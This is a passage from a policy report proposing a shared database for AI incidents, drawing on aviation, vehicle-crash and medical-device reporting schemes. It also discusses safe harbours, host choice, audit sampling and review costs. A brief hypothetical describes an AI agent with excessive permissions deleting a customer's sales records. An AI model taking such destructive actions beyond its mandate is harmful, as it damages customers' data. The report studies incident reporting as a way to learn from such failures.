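Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined such data across airlines. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data under agreements with each airline. More than 40 airlines take part, and together they operate nearly all US commercial airline flights. Each can compare its rates with the group average but cannot see a named competitor's figures. This benchmark gives airlines an incentive to join that is unrelated to the law, and an AI database could offer providers the same incentive.

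ASIAS is not public, however: outsiders see selected findings but cannot search the data. ASIAS therefore shows that rivals will pool their logs with a trusted third party, but not that they will let everyone read the results. The speeds and altitudes in a flight recorder are also easier to share than chat logs, which may contain confessions or trade secrets. Engineers can define an excessive rate of descent with a number, but people have to judge whether medical advice was dangerous. Finally, airlines have a common interest in safety because one airline's crash frightens passengers away from all of them. AI providers have some of that interest, but they also compete partly by claiming that their models are safer.

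### Public crash reports on automated driving

Since June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it publishes the reports.

The order produced data that no voluntary scheme had, but the most useful parts are often missing. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information, and Tesla has done so for its crash descriptions and software versions. When *The Washington Post* sued for the withheld data, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use it to judge how well each version worked. AI providers could make the same argument about model versions, but engineers need the version to tell whether an update fixed a fault. The database should require contributors to report the version, and allow a delay only while a fault remains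 dangerous.

The counts also made the companies with the best information look worse. In its first summary, in June 2022, NHTSA listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned that the figures could not be used to compare companies, but many news outlets did so in their headlines.

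Compulsory reports can also be incomplete. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of the whole event but left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An AI provider would similarly have the transcript of an incident, so if reporting is compulsory, someone needs the power to check the reports against the original evidence.

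### Medical device reports that cannot give rates

MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of medical device problems, shows that even a very large collection of reports can establish little. The FDA receives over two million reports a year. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported, some reports are wrong, and the database doesn't record how many times people used the device safely.

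An AI database can avoid the last of these weaknesses because providers' logs include the harmless conversations, whereas a pacemaker manufacturer has no comparable record of every heartbeat.

MAUDE also shows a risk of grouping recurring failures, which earlier sections recommended. For years the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in summaries that it kept out of the public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden summaries covered nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the program and released the data. Its current summaries appear in MAUDE with the number of events each covers. An AI database should also publish the number of incidents behind each grouped record, because readers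 could otherwise mistake thousands of failures for one.

### What a safe harbour should cover

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a candid report will not be used against whoever makes it, within stated limits. GovAI wants governments to pilot one for early reports of AI incidents. Waiving fines, as the FAA does, would help only a little, because a lawsuit over a death could cost a US provider far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million. To change companies' behaviour, a safe harbour would probably also have to bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence.

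Legal protection for contributing companies should cover the report but not the underlying facts. US law has made this distinction for hospitals since 2005. The analyses they prepare for an outside patient safety organisation have mostly stayed out of court, but patients' medical records have not. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) uses a similar test. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an employee gets the fullest protection only if their report is the sole source of the evidence, so they lose it if a complaint or an air traffic controller's report covers the same event.

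Suppose an agent deletes a customer's sales records, and the provider reports ten days later that it had given the agent too many permissions. The customer could still sue, obtain the log through the court and question the engineers, but it could not show the jury the provider's own analysis.

The promise should not cover:

- deliberate or criminal acts;
- reports that are false or leave out something important, as Cruise's did;
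- a fault that the provider already knew about and had not tried to fix;
- compensation owed to anyone who was hurt;
- any report that another law requires, which the provider must still file on time.

A limit on protection for each fault makes more sense here than the FAA's condition of five years without a violation. A pilot can fly for a whole career without a violation, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users will have some kind of failure every week and could not meet that condition. The provider would instead be protected the first time it reported a fault, and would lose that protection if the same fault recurred because it never made the promised fix.

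Critics can reasonably object that even this version would shield negligence. The raw log of an agent's work may run to a thousand pages, and a victim's lawyer who receives nothing else may never find the cause that the provider's engineers explained in two paragraphs. Supporters reply that without protection the engineers would not have written those paragraphs, or would have written them for the company's lawyers, who could keep them confidential anyway. Aviation offers some support for the supporters' view. Reports to ASRS have multiplied over 50 years, but nobody knows how many people would have reported without the waiver.

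The dispute partly reflects a conflict between learning and accountability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compared nine US industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both aims, because fines deter people from submitting the most informative reports. It suggests a separate system for each. A sensible pilot would therefore begin with near misses and harmful outputs with no known victim, because protecting those reports would not deprive anyone of evidence. Governments could extend the pilot to confirmed harms if contributions rose and audits showed that the reports were honest.

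### Choosing a host

The table compares five possible hosts. Much depends on details such as who funds a non-profit or what an agency can legally demand.

| Host | Independence | Access to logs | Legal powers | Funding | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company consortium | Weak | Good, because members hold the logs | None beyond its contracts | Members' fees | Probably strong |
| Non-profit | Strong if providers don't fund it | Whatever providers agree to | None | Grants, often short-term | Limited by its budget |
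| Government agency | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Could be compulsory | Whatever the law grants | Public budget, open to cuts | Strong, but an attractive target |
| International body | Fairly strong | Indirect, through member states | Almost none over companies | Members' contributions | Members may not trust each other with unrepaired flaws |
| Mixed design | Strong if no single funder dominates | Contracts, with a regulator's powers in reserve | Held by the regulator, not the host | Fees and public money | Strongest if transcripts stay with providers |

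The FMF could start soonest, since the largest developers already exchange information through it. But the public would have little reason to trust a list of failures that the companies had edited. The FMF's channel is also designed for threats and dangerous capabilities, so it would probably exclude incidents such as an AI system giving someone the wrong deadline for benefits or deleting a folder.

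The AIID is independent and already publishes records, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that the database's top contributors mostly come from civil society and that databases like it lack support from industry and government. For comparison, the paper describes a directory of dam failures that draws on several federal programmes, professional bodies and dam engineers. Eight of the nine industries the paper examined do not rely on independent databases alone.

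A government-run database has several supporters in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the non-profit Future Society called for a national database where companies could report incidents. The Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have also backed the idea.

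NIST would be the obvious candidate to run the database because, like NASA in aviation, it doesn't regulate the companies that would contribute. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. At the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management* set out plans for guidance on responding to misuse, malfunction and attacks on AI. The workshop report, published in November, lists incident information sharing, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST has not announced a database.

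Public funding is not entirely safe either. When NASA asked for comments on ASRS in 2025, some pilots feared that the government would cut the program, although Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, quotes an assurance that this was a routine review. Changes in policy could also affect a federal AI database, and foreign providers might hesitate to report their failures to the US government.

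An international body could solve the last problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, runs separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. In aviation, Britain, Canada, Brazil and other countries instead copied ASRS and then formed a group to exchange experience. Aviation's approach looks more realistic for AI, because a treaty could take years. The OECD could help by maintaining a common format, so that national databases could exchange records and recognise duplicates.

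A mixed design seems best. An independent non-profit would receive the records, edit them and run the audits. A regulator would grant the safe harbour and could demand evidence if a company refused to cooperate, but could not search the host's files for cases to punish. NASA describes itself as a similar independent third party between the regulator and the industry, and it plays the same role for railways. The transcripts would stay with the providers, so a breach of the host would expose fewer secrets.

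Such a host would still need providers to join. It could offer them private benchmarks, as ASIAS does, and early warnings of faults that other providers had found. Governments and other large customers could encourage them to join by buying only from providers that contribute. If the most important providers still refused, legislators would have a strong case for making participation compulsory.

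### Operating rules

The three-grade rule proposed earlier should decide which cases are admitted, whoever submits them. A provider that joins would have to submit every qualifying case it finds, because providers that could choose would submit their least embarrassing failures. Deployers, users, employees and people harmed by someone else's AI system could also submit cases, and the host would ask the provider for the matching transcript. Other sources add a lot even where one dominates. Estimates in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggest that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

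**Audit.** Every quarter, auditors would check a random sample of each contributor's transcripts on the contributor's premises:

1. The provider lists the reference number of every transcript in its logs for the period, with a mark on those it flagged, and gives the host a fingerprint of the list. It cannot then change the list unnoticed.
2. The auditors compare the length of the list with billing and usage data, to check that the provider has not left out a whole set of transcripts, as Anthropic accidentally did in July.
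3. They choose transcripts at random, mostly from flagged cases that the provider dismissed, with a smaller number from the unflagged ones.
4. They read the transcripts and publish how many qualifying incidents the provider had wrongly dismissed or missed.

If auditors read 300 dismissed flags and find no incidents, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the provider's dismissed flags were real incidents. A provider that dismissed 20,000 flags could still have left out almost 200 incidents. The audit therefore deters companies from discarding cases in large numbers but cannot guarantee that they reported every one. A provider that fails should have to review all its dismissed flags, and should lose the safe harbour if it hid cases deliberately.

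**Correction and appeal.** Providers, deployers and anyone affected by an incident could ask for a correction. An editor who had not worked on the record would answer within 30 days. If the dispute continued, it would go to a panel of three people, none of them paid by the companies involved. Meanwhile the record would stay up with a "disputed" label and a short reply from whoever objected. A provider could have an error fixed but could not have an accurate record removed just because it was embarrassing. Privacy requests need a faster route, in which the editor hides the detail before considering the arguments.

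**Equal treatment.** A provider that searches harder will find more incidents, as NHTSA's figures for Tesla illustrate, so the host should never rank companies by number of records. Suppose two providers each handle 10 million conversations a year:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations searched | 100% | 10%, chosen at random |
| Recall of the search | 85% | 50% |
| Incidents found | 170 | 15 |
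| Estimated true total | 200 | 300 |
| Estimated rate per million conversations | 20 | 30 |

A looks more than eleven times as dangerous as B by number of records, but its estimated rate is a third lower. Even the corrected comparison is uncertain, because B has only fifteen cases and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 49 per million. The host should publish the rate with its range, or no rate if the provider has not measured its recall. The host should also let a provider that improves its search add old incidents without treating them as new failures.

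### What the review would cost

The budget depends mostly on how many records arrive and how long each takes to process. Suppose 12 providers each submit 20 records a month after grouping recurring failures, or 2,880 a year in total. The times below are assumptions that a pilot would have to test.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and labelling | 3 hours per record | 8,640 |
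| Second editor's check, including the attempt to identify people | 1.5 hours per record | 4,320 |
| Independent labelling to measure agreement | 1 hour for each of 288 records | 288 |
| Corrections and appeals | 10 hours for each of 144 disputed records | 1,440 |
| Audits | 300 transcripts per provider each quarter, 10 minutes each | 2,400 |
| Total | | 17,088 |

If each reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year for these tasks, the host needs about 12 reviewers. At $150,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $1.8 million. Another $1.2 million for security, lawyers and management would bring the total to $3 million a year, or $250,000 per provider.

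This would be trivial for the largest developers, but a small company might not be able to afford it, so fees should rise with usage. No provider should pay so much that it could threaten the host by leaving. Public money could cover the audits, where independence matters most.

Without grouping, the host might receive ten times as many records, and would then need about 86 people instead of nine to edit and check them. The host could also copy NASA's practice of briefly categorising every report and fully analysing only some. It would spend the full 4.5 hours on severe cases and new kinds of failure, and record another example of a familiar error by adding one to the count on an existing record.
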